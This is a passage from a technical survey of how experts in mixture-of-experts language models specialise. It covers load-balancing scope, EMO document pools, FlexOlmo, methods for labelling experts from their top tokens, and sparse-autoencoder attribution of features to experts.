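Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also write each hidden state as μ + ξ, where μ is the part that all tokens in the batch share and ξ is what distinguishes one token from the others. Because μ adds the same amounts to every token's scores, it pushes all tokens towards the same experts. They prove, for small scores, that a router trained only for balance ends up giving μ an equal score for every expert, which cancels its effect on the choice. In a batch of pure code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code, so the router learns not to use it. In a mixed batch, the difference between code and prose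 is in ξ, so the router can still use it.

Trained models offer some support for this result. In gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss, hidden states become more alike with depth, but beyond layer 11 the router's scores do not, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Moonlight and Trinity Mini, which were trained without the loss, don't suppress the shared direction in this way. However, they were also trained with a different optimiser, and Trinity Mini's hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so there is less to suppress.

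### What changing the scope does

Qiu and colleagues tested their remedy by training models of three sizes. The smallest has 64 routed or shared experts in each layer, and the larger two have 160. The table shows the results of computing the loss over more sequences. Lower perplexity is better, MMLU is the exam benchmark from the previous section, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced over | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
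|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0 → 49.8 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15B / 2.5B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0 → 60.8 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0 → 57.3 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

Expert use also changed. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code, maths or English literature, and on literature most experts had about the same frequency. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on maths. This is a clear preference, since a layer that picked 4 of 64 experts at random would select each with a frequency of about 0.06. But an expert with a frequency of 0.2 still processes only a fifth of the maths tokens, so popular accounts of "the maths expert" overstate its role.

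General Chinese text, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many high-frequency experts, which hardly overlapped with those for code. General English text had few high-frequency experts. Global balancing thus separated languages and formats more clearly than it separated law from literature in the same language.

Global balancing counts tokens over 512 sequences instead of four, so its better scores could come from a less noisy count or from more varied tokens. As a control, Qiu and colleagues computed *f*ᵢ from a random sample of tokens drawn from the whole global batch but no larger than a micro-batch. In the smallest model, trained on 120 billion tokens, perplexity was 8.167 with micro-batch balancing, 8.038 with global balancing and 8.041 with the random sample. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number. Qiu and colleagues report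 this control only for quality, but the argument about code documents also implies that variety is what matters.

Weakening the micro-batch loss did not work nearly as well. The best of the lower weights reduced perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154. In a 100,000-step run, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over two sequences throughout and 7.199 with balancing over 512 throughout. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps gave 7.283, so the first tenth of training had already determined a good part of the outcome. Global balancing slows training somewhat because individual processors can have uneven loads. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly, or 2.6% more slowly when a very weak micro-batch loss was added back.

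Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, reached the same conclusion at Amazon with a different test. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts, such as Korean, Hebrew and Thai. The models had one layer with 32 experts and used four for each token, so each language could have four experts to itself. To measure what they call routing purity, they took the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language and averaged these shares across experts. Across 98 configurations, the number of sequences in the balancing calculation mattered much more than the choice among four balancing methods. Capping each expert's tokens and skipping the excess, as some training systems do, prevented specialisation.

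Scripts are about the easiest domains to tell apart, so high purity here doesn't imply that the same settings would separate biology from law. Falke and colleagues also trained a model with 9.6 billion parameters on an ordinary English-heavy training mix. Wider balancing again improved its predictions, most of all on specialised material such as arXiv papers and maths, but they didn't measure purity for this model.

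Their reference router is perhaps more relevant to dedicated domain experts. It reserves four experts for each language and sends that language's tokens to them by rule. The model did worse when they applied this rule to every token than it did with ordinary learned routing. But it did better than with any learned router they tried when they applied the rule only to the half of the tokens that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and left the rest to route freely. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages, and the model seems to benefit when languages share experts for them.

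### Balancing without a loss

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) replaces the usual load-balancing loss with a bias added to each expert's score when the layer picks the top *k*. After each training step, the bias goes up by a fixed amount if the expert received less than the average load, and down by the same amount if it received more. In models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, this gave lower perplexity than the usual loss, and the busiest expert received about 4% more than an even share of the tokens.

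An expert's bias is the same for every token, so it can make the expert less likely to be chosen overall, but not for code in particular. Domains should therefore separate more easily. DeepSeek's developers compared two models with 16 billion parameters, one with a balancing loss and one with biases. As expected, the model with biases had clearer differences in expert use between domains.

However, the comparison changed the scope of balancing as well as the method. The loss worked on each sequence, while the biases responded to the load over a whole batch. As Qiu and colleagues note, DeepSeek's developers also tried a loss computed over the whole batch and found that it performed about as well as the biases. Qiu and colleagues also found little difference with 512 sequences, where perplexity was 8.08 for the biases and 8.04 for the loss. With only four sequences, the biases did worse, at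 8.52 against 8.17. The scope of balancing thus explains DeepSeek's result at least as well as the absence of a loss. DeepSeek-V3 also still uses a very weak balancing loss for each sequence to prevent extreme imbalance, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Mixtral's start and OLMoE's exception

Mixtral's routing may also be even because its experts began as copies of one dense network. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that they did, and Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also think it likely. In this technique, called sparse upcycling, developers copy a trained dense model's feed-forward network into every expert of a layer, add a new router and continue training.

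At the start of such training, all the experts compute the same function *E*(*x*). If the weights of the two chosen experts sum to 1, the layer's output is

$$g_1 E(x) + g_2 E(x) = E(x)$$

whichever two the router picks. Next-token prediction then gives the router no reason to prefer one expert to another, and the experts can only grow apart gradually as they happen to receive different tokens.

This is a plausible inference, but Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the weak specialisation of Mixtral and most other models to micro-batch balancing. Starting from copies is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for mixing domains. The standard eight-expert model in *ReMoE* was trained from scratch and still mixed them. In FlexOlmo, described below, experts start as copies but become specialists because each then trains on different text.

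OLMoE does not fit the balancing explanation well. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that OLMoE's developers used micro-batch balancing, but the model has some of the strongest domain preferences in any routing count. This may be because web pages dominated its training data. Most micro-batches may have contained little else, so rare arXiv papers could go to a few experts with little effect on the overall balance. This explanation suggests that the contents of a micro-batch matter as well as the number of sequences it holds, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

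### EMO and its document pools

Wang, Bhagia and Min wanted users to be able to extract a small group of experts for one domain and run only those experts. They reasoned that tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes all the tokens in a training document share a limited pool of experts, without using subject labels.

In each layer, the router scores every token in the document as usual and converts the scores to probabilities. The model averages these probabilities over the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. For each token, it then sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and selects the top *k* experts.

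Suppose a layer has four experts, with *d* = 2 and *k* = 1, and a document has only three tokens:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enzyme | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| binds | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. A standard layer would send "the" to expert 3, which might handle articles in all kinds of text, but EMO has to send it to expert 2. Over many such documents, the experts that handle biology's technical terms must also learn to handle the ordinary words around them.

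If *d* stayed the same throughout training, the model would work well only with groups of that size. In a shorter trial, a model trained with *d* fixed at 32 scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but 33.6% with all 128. EMO therefore draws *d* at random for each document, from *k* to the full number of routed experts. In the same trial, this raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

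The pools also need global load balancing, which balances expert use over many documents. Each document can then use a small pool, as long as different documents use different pools. Wang, Bhagia and Min found that balancing within each micro-batch made training unstable, because it pushes a document's tokens towards many experts while the pool restricts them to a few.

The researchers trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens. It has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. To extract a group of experts for a subject such as physics or law, they ran sample questions through the model, ranked each layer's experts by average routing probability and kept only the top few. A single prompt with a few worked examples was enough to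 choose a good group.

EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy with 25% of its experts kept, and about 3 points with 12.5% kept. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. It had scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so losing 15 points would leave it not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With only eight experts per layer, the standard model answered a simple word problem about two friends' sleep with a long string of "2005", while EMO solved it.

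They also took a standard model trained on 1 trillion tokens and applied document pools only during a final 50 billion tokens of training. The last column shows the result.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU (%) | EMO, MMLU-Pro (%) | Pools added late, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 32.1 |

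Adding pools late in training recovered much of what the standard model loses, though starting with pools worked better. This suggests that a model's early division of labour isn't completely fixed.

These results show that a small group is nearly enough for its subject, and random groups of the same size did far worse. They don't show how exclusive the groups are. Giving biology questions to the group chosen for law would help test that. The averages also leave out the benchmarks' miscellaneous "other" category, on which small groups from a shorter EMO run did worse than small models trained from scratch. One would expect this if the knowledge for general questions is spread over many groups.

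Other evidence suggests the groups do differ. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared average expert use across 24 human-labelled kinds of web document. In the standard model, most pairs of kinds had a cosine similarity above 0.6, while in EMO the similarity was below 0.4, especially in later layers.

They also sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities and had Claude Code, an AI coding tool, describe each cluster. The standard model's clusters had descriptions such as "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". EMO's included health and medicine, US politics and elections, and film and music reviews. Some of this follows from the training method, since tokens that share a pool are bound to have similar routing. But nothing in the method forces two medical documents to use the same pool, so the grouping by subject is a real finding. EMO also has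 a separate cluster for the first token of each document, which the router has to place before any context reveals the subject.

Wang, Bhagia and Min appear to have trained the standard model with global balancing as well, and its tokens still grouped mainly by grammar. Global balancing only removes a pressure against domain groups, while document pools create a pressure towards them.

The full EMO model scores slightly below the standard model on four of five measures, though Wang, Bhagia and Min describe it as matching the standard model. It is behind by 0.8 points on both MMLU-Pro and a set of nine multiple-choice tests, by 1.8 on a set of tests that require written answers, and by 1.9 on GSM8K. It is ahead by 0.4 points on MMLU.

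### Experts with domains that people assign

A more direct way to get a code expert is to train one on code. In Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, developers divide the data into domains, train a separate dense model on each, and merge the models into one mixture-of-experts model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) explain in *FlexOlmo* that the merged model then needs further training on all the data together. That is a problem if the data belong to different organisations that can't share them.

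FlexOlmo avoids this last step. Each data owner starts from the same public model and makes a layer with two experts, both copies of the public feed-forward network. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on their own data. The new expert's row in the router starts as the average embedding (a vector summarising content) of documents from that domain, and trains along with the expert. To merge the experts, developers put them side by side and stack their router rows into one matrix.

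Shi and colleagues used seven domains: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, maths and Reddit. The merged model improved on the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms across 31 tasks. It also beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained with the same amount of computation and with access to all the data. Wang, Bhagia and Min argue that domains fixed by people are ambiguous and restrict what a model can learn, but this result suggests that the restriction need not hurt performance much.

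Even in FlexOlmo, the label "news expert" describes an expert's training data better than how the model uses it. The router still chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, and Shi and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to combining experts in this way. On some benchmarks, training on any single domain's data had not improved on the public model, but combining several experts did.

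## Naming an expert from its top-ranked tokens

In a domain count, researchers start with a subject and look for its experts. They can also start with an expert, rank tokens or passages by how strongly they are associated with it, and choose a name that fits the top of the list. Descriptions of individual experts usually come from this kind of activation ranking. The name depends heavily on how researchers rank the tokens, and it may fit the rest of the list poorly.

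### Early token tables

*BASE Layers* (Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. Its model had one layer of 128 experts and sent each token to a single expert. A table lists the five tokens that each of 21 experts processed most often. One list was "year", "years", "billion", "million" and "tonnes". Another was "said", "says", "means", "noting" and "out". The list closest to a single subject contained "business", "bank" and "financial", but also "science" and "school".

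Lewis and colleagues concluded that the model assigned tokens mainly by fairly superficial signals. However, they had picked out the 21 experts, and a list of single words favours experts that respond to single words. They noted that many of the other experts depended on longer context, which is harder to show in a table.

*ST-MoE* (2022) has a similar table for a model with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. One encoder expert received verbs such as "died", "fell" and "closed", and another received visual words such as "dark", "upper" and "yellow". Others handled punctuation, proper names or numbers. These were also selected examples, and many other experts had no clear pattern.

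The decoder showed no meaningful specialisation. The researchers measured how widely each layer spread the markers for missing text across its experts. In the encoder, the spread was equivalent to an even split over about three to nine of the 32 experts, compared with about 30 in the decoder. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) reprints parts of both tables and warns that they give only a narrow view of the tokens reaching each expert.

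### Vocabulary specialisation in OLMoE

Ranking tokens by count has an obvious problem, which is that common words tend to come first. Muennighoff and colleagues instead ranked them by the share of each token's occurrences that went to the expert:

$$\text{vocabulary specialisation}(E_i, x) = \frac{N_{x,E_i}}{N_x}$$

Here *N*ₓ is the number of times token *x* occurs, and *N*ₓ,ᴱᵢ is how many of those times the router chose expert *i*. The paper's main table counts only the first of the router's eight choices. The rows below give some of the top tokens for six experts in OLMoE's layer 7.

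| Expert | Tokens and the share of their occurrences sent to the expert |
|---|---|
| 7 | Him 100%, Jesus 98%, God 90%, pray 81%, Quran 80% |
| 3 | grandmother 92%, brother 91%, Daisy 83%, daughter 78%, mum 75% |
| 43 | Armenian 100%, Iraq 95%, Iran 92%, Singapore 88%, western 86% |
| 37 | Sunday 100%, Olympic 100%, Christmas 100%, rugby 100% |
| 4 | sq 89%, Main 70%, reversal 69%, YR 63%, PCR 46% |
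| 0 | icillin 100%, pills 93%, login 82%, Essay 81%, password 81% |

The first three lists are easy to read as religion, family and places, and they look much more like topics than the lists in *BASE Layers*. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that expert 4 specialises in measurements, which fits "sq" and "YR" but not "Main" or "reversal". Expert 0 is hard to match to any school subject, though its tokens would all fit in spam.

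Each percentage is the share of one token's occurrences that were routed to the expert, so it doesn't show what the expert mostly processes. If religious words made up 0.1% of the text and expert 7 were the first choice for all of them, they would still be only about 6% of its first-choice tokens, assuming an average load.

Some of the perfect scores may also be due to luck. Muennighoff and colleagues left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, but ten is still a small sample. A token that goes to an expert 70% of the time in the long run has about a 3% chance of going there all ten times, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

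A second set of lists was based on the token the model was about to predict. For expert 7, this list included "Him" (94%), "sin" (90%) and "Lord" (68%). In later layers, routing depended more on the predicted token than on the token being read, so a list of input tokens is a poorer guide to experts deeper in the model.

### Part of speech and context

Many of the early lists group words by grammar. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested whether this holds more generally. They ran 5,000 English sentences, with each word tagged by part of speech, through six models. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the *k* experts that handled the most tokens and calculated their combined share of that part of speech. The share averaged 49% in OLMoE, compared with 12.5% if tokens were spread evenly, and 50% in Mixtral,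 compared with 25%.

The even spread is an easy baseline to exceed, because some experts receive more tokens than others. If a few experts receive many tokens of every kind, the busiest *k* will exceed the baseline for every part of speech even if routing doesn't depend on grammar. Antoine and colleagues also compared each expert's mix of parts of speech with the mix in the whole corpus, which avoids this problem. They again found differences, though they say the size of this measure is hard to interpret.

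They then trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech using only the list of experts the token had passed through. The network was right for 75% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model, while always guessing each word's most common part of speech was right for 91%. So the path through the experts carries a lot of grammatical information, but possibly only because the router selects experts based on the word itself. The experiment can't distinguish routing by grammar from routing by word, especially since the same words could occur in both the training and the test data.

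Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested whether routing depends on context as well as on the word itself. They took pairs of words that people had rated for similarity and measured how well the ratings correlated with the similarity of the words' routing in Switch, an older encoder-decoder model. In the encoder, the average correlation rose from 0.28 for isolated words to 0.38 when the words appeared in their sentences. In the decoder it hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.23. The encoder also routed a word more consistently across two sentences when the word had the same meaning in both. Context therefore affects routing, but much of the routing still follows the word itself, and a token table can show only that part.

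### Labels written by a language model

Someone still has to read the token table and think of a name. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this step for the neurons of GPT-2, a dense model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They showed GPT-4 passages marked with a neuron's activation on each token and asked it for a short explanation. To score the explanation, they had GPT-4 predict the activations from the explanation alone and compared the predictions with the real values.

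According to OpenAI's announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024), the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of neurons scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, and found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts they were supposed to represent.

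Herbst and colleagues use a similar procedure for whole experts. They had already found that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated concepts than neurons in dense models do, so they reasoned that an expert might be simple enough to describe in a sentence. They took one random 32-token passage from each document in a version of the Pile until they had 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 passages.

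To measure how strongly an expert acts on a passage, they multiply the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, since a heavily weighted expert may still output almost nothing. The passage's score is the highest value that any of its tokens reaches:

$$\text{score}(s, E_i) = \max_{x \in s}\; g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

In the toy layer from the first section, expert 3 scores about 0.85 and expert 1 only about 0.21, despite its larger weight.

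For each expert they kept the 40 highest-scoring passages and showed 20 of them, chosen at random, to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google language model. They marked every token in each passage that the router had sent to the expert and listed up to five of the highest-scoring tokens. Beside each listed token they added the three tokens that the expert's output most favours as the next token, found with a technique called the logit lens.

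In the model's last step, an unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. The logit lens applies that matrix directly to one expert's output, as if no later layers existed. Suppose the toy vocabulary has the tokens "catalyses", "the" and "prison", with vectors (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Expert 3's output of (−1, 3) gives them scores of 3, −1 and −4, so the expert promotes "catalyses". The results are noisy in early layers, because many later layers still transform the hidden state before the model makes its prediction.

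Gemini used this material to write a description of 3 to 12 words. To test the description, Herbst and colleagues gave it back to Gemini with 20 new passages. Ten came from the rest of the expert's top 40, and the other ten were passages where different experts in the same layer had been active. Gemini had to decide whether the marked tokens in each passage fitted the description. Its answers were scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted passages that belonged to the expert) and recall (the share of the expert's passages that Gemini accepted). F1 is 1 only if both are perfect.

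### Different rankings, different names

Researchers have ranked an expert's tokens by count, by share of occurrences, by router weight, and by weight times output length. These measures can easily produce different rankings. The table shows an invented expert with a different top token for each measure.

| Token | Times received | Share of the token's occurrences | Router weight | Output length | Weight × length |
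|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 2% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Golgi | 12 | 100% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| enzyme | 60 | 60% | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 |
| } | 5 | 0.5% | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 |

A researcher who counts tokens would call this an expert for common words, while one who uses shares or router weights would call it a biology expert. By Herbst and colleagues' measure, it would be an expert for closing brackets, although it has received only five. If we instead add up its contributions for each token, "the" comes first again with a total of 100, compared with 72 for "enzyme" and 10 for the bracket.

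None of these rankings is wrong, but they measure different things. Weight times output length is probably the best measure of how much an expert affects a single token. But ranking passages by their maximum bases the label only on the tokens where the expert scores highest. An average expert in OLMoE would process 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and its top 40 passages would be selected for just 40 of those.

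Herbst and colleagues also labelled the experts in OLMoE's layer 7, using different text and a different measure from Muennighoff and colleagues. Their labels match the clear names from the earlier ranking but mostly don't match the doubtful ones. The label for expert 7 begins "Religious and biblical terminology". Expert 3's label mentions "family members and relationships", expert 43's mentions "geopolitical entities", and expert 37's mentions sporting and temporal contexts. For expert 4, the supposed measurement expert, the label is numerical values and identifiers in code and mathematical notation, which is only loosely similar. For expert 0, which had "pills" and "password" near the top of its list, the label is technical metadata in code, scientific protocols and legal headers.

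### How good the labels are

Herbst and colleagues labelled all the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of ERNIE-4.5 and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B, about a thousand in total. Most had F1 scores above 0.8, and those in Qwen3 often scored above 0.9.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test passages belong to the expert. If Gemini accepted all 20 passages, F1 would be 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). A description that fits all ten of the expert's passages and five of the other ten has an F1 of 0.8.

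Vague labels are common in the early layers. In OLMoE's layer 1, one expert is labeled "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers" and another "Mid-word tokens in proper nouns, technical terms, and non-English names". Both labels may well be true, but they don't show how the two experts differ. Since the ten positive passages come from the top 40, even a perfect score doesn't measure what else the expert does.

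A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. One OLMoE expert was labeled "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues found that it responds to fragments such as "iy" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking fragments. It also fired on the name of the financial website GuruFocus. They concluded that the expert detects spelling patterns and has little to do with meaning.

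Gemini made the opposite mistake with an expert in Qwen3, which it described as handling connectors within "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions". The expert responded to explanations and general truths on any subject, but Gemini assigned it a domain because its top passages included Murphy's Law and Socrates. This time the F1 test caught the error, giving the label a score of only 0.30.

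### Tasks or domains

Herbst and colleagues sort the labels into four kinds of role.

| Role | Example | What it responds to | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | Chemical and biological word endings, such as "amine" | Further word fragments |
| Syntactic | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | "and", "or" and similar words | Likely continuations, such as "alike" |
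| Semantic | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | Mathematical notation in LaTeX | Closing braces |

They also describe a few extremely narrow experts. One in Qwen3 handles the administrative geography of Iran. Another, in OLMoE's layer 14, completes role-playing game vocabulary. The router mostly sends it ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into" from texts about games, and it promotes terms such as "raid", "dungeon" and "damage".

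Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, rather than acting as broad domain specialists or simple token processors. In a summary for non-specialists, they say their analysis settles the debate.

Their labels don't really support such a firm conclusion. They acknowledge that the semantic experts come close to what people would call domain experts. About a dozen of the 64 labels in OLMoE's layer 7 name a subject area, such as religion, careers or medical research. Most of the others describe grammar, punctuation or formatting, so topic experts do exist in that layer but seem to be a minority.

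Whether an expert has a task or a domain is also often a matter of wording. The expert for role-playing games could be called a "gaming expert" or a "completer of gaming terms". Herbst and colleagues' instructions to Gemini favour the second kind of label, because they ask for the expert's "computational role" and a "functional description". Their sample answer calls an expert that fires on "New" and promotes "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey" a "named-entity completer". If they had asked which subject each expert covers, Gemini would presumably have named more subjects. The short passages may also favour task labels, since 32 tokens often show a grammatical pattern more clearly than the subject of a document.

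### The trigger-and-target test

A label should also predict what an expert does with new text. Herbst and colleagues tested this on ten random experts in each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. Given only an expert's label, Gemini wrote 20 examples, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the examples by hand.

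They then ran the 600 examples through the model and used direct logit attribution to measure how much each expert in the layer added to the target's score. This method works like the logit lens for a single token, but adjusts for the model's final rescaling. In most cases, the labelled expert was either the largest contributor or among the top eight. On control examples written for other experts in the same layer, the router didn't choose the labelled expert in 80% of cases.

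The top-eight result mostly shows that the router chose the expert. OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any chosen expert that raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. The 80% figure for the controls is unremarkable on its own, because random routing would leave a given expert out 87.5% of the time. But the router chose the expert for most of the examples that matched its label and only 20% of those that didn't, so the labels do predict routing on sentences that weren't used to make them.

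The test measures an expert's direct contribution to the model's output, and cases where the labelled expert ranked first among the 64 are good evidence that it does what its label describes. Herbst and colleagues present this as causal evidence, but they didn't remove or change any expert, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have predicted "room" just as well without the labelled expert.

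### The argument from cluster size

Labels written by a language model are soft evidence, so Herbst and colleagues add a numerical argument that doesn't use them. They grouped the tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters with similar unembedding vectors. They did this five times, with 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. For each expert, they then worked out the proportion *P* of its tokens that fell in each cluster, and compared it with the layer's average proportions *Q* using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

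$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log_2\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*. The divergence is 0 if the expert matches its layer and 1 if the two have no clusters in common. They calculated it once for the tokens that an expert receives and once for the tokens that it promotes. These are the results for three of the experts described above.

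| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX closing braces | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| "Non-Western names" | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Across OLMoE's late layers, the divergence for promoted tokens was also far higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues argue that broad domain specialists would have scored highly with ten clusters, and that the experts must therefore specialise in narrow tasks.

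The trouble is that the divergence tends to rise with finer clusters whatever the expert does. Merging two clusters can hide a difference between an expert and its layer but can never create one, so splitting a cluster can only keep the divergence the same or increase it. (The five groupings aren't exact subdivisions of one another, so here this is a strong tendency and not a strict rule.)

A pure biology expert would follow the same pattern. If biology is one of ten broad clusters and makes up 10% of the tokens that the layer promotes, an expert that promotes only biology tokens has a divergence of 0.76. Splitting biology into genetics and ecology, which are equally common in the layer, raises the divergence to 0.77 if 80% of the expert's tokens are about genetics, even though the expert still promotes only biology tokens.

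Herbst and colleagues subtract a baseline, which is the divergence an expert would have by chance if it drew the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average. This matters most with 5,000 clusters, because a limited sample never matches the average exactly, and the mismatch grows with the number of clusters. Subtracting the baseline removes this sampling noise, but it leaves the increase that comes from dividing real preferences more finely, because the random expert has no preferences.

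Even the noise correction may be too small for promoted tokens, because it treats every token as an independent draw. The tokens that an expert promotes at one position are often near-duplicates, such as `}` and `}}`.

The low scores with ten clusters are more informative than the rise. An expert that promoted only one of ten equally common clusters would score 0.76, while the experts in the table score about 0.1 or less. But this is evidence against domain experts only if the ten clusters are domains. Herbst and colleagues say that small numbers of clusters capture broad topics such as biology, but their example from the ten-cluster grouping is a set of word stems that includes "analys", "walked" and "argued". Their examples from the groupings of 50 and 100 are three-digit numbers and fragments in capital letters. Only the examples from the two finest groupings include recognisable subjects,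 such as economics and computing with 1,000 clusters and bees with 5,000.

An economics expert could therefore score low with ten clusters and high with 1,000, just as a bracket-closing expert does. Telling the two apart would require calculating the same curve for an artificial expert that promotes only economic vocabulary and comparing it with the real experts' curves. Herbst and colleagues don't report this comparison.

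## Breaking an expert's work into finer features

A short label based on an expert's strongest passages can cover only a small part of what the expert does. Two studies from late 2026 use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations into many thousands of narrow features, describe each feature, and match the features to experts. Zhuo and colleagues mostly find that an expert's features form a coherent subfield, while Lasy and colleagues mostly find bundles of unrelated features.

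### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector *y* into a much longer list of feature activations *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *y* from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}})\big)$$

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

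The encoder matrix has one row per feature. Multiplying a row by *y* measures how far *y* points in that feature's direction, and the bias shifts the result. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the largest few. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by that feature's output vector and adds up the results.

Training makes the rebuilt vector ŷ as close to *y* as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent a recurring pattern in the data, which people can often describe in a few words. For example, Zhuo and colleagues found features for import statements in Java and for polynomial long division.

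Zhuo and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each SAE takes its layer's output, which is 2,048 numbers long, as input and has 1,048,576 features, of which at most 100 are active on any token. At layer 30, the features leave 25.1% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues warn that an SAE can split one concept among several features, or let one feature absorb part of another.

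*The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) points out that an SAE in this position is also limited because it receives only the sum of the experts' outputs, with no record of which expert added what.

### Dividing a feature among experts

Zhuo and colleagues recover that record with some algebra. If *w*ₘ is the encoder row for feature *m* and *b*ₘ is its bias, an active feature has the value *w*ₘ · *y* + *b*ₘ. The layer's output *y* is itself a weighted sum of expert outputs, so

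$$z_m = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\; w_m \cdot E_i(x) + b_m$$

Each term in the sum is one expert's contribution to the feature. The split is exact, but the features only approximate the layer's output.

In the toy layer from the first section, expert 1 had a weight of 0.73 and an output of (0.2, 0.2), and expert 3 had a weight of 0.27 and an output of (−1, 3). A feature with encoder row (1, 2) and bias −0.5 receives 0.73 × 0.6, or about 0.44, from expert 1 and 0.27 × 5, or about 1.35, from expert 3. Its activation is about 1.29 after the bias. Expert 3 supplies 75% of the experts' total, although the router gave it only 27% of the weight.

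Some contributions are negative. A strong negative contribution can switch a feature off and so go unobserved, which means statistics on negative contributions would miss the largest ones. Zhuo and colleagues therefore set negative contributions to zero before calculating each expert's share. They average each expert's shares over all the tokens on which the feature is active and call the result the contribution fraction. An expert "dominates" a feature if its fraction is at least 0.2.

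Suppose the toy feature is active on just three tokens, with these shares:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enzyme | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| protein | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| catalyst | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
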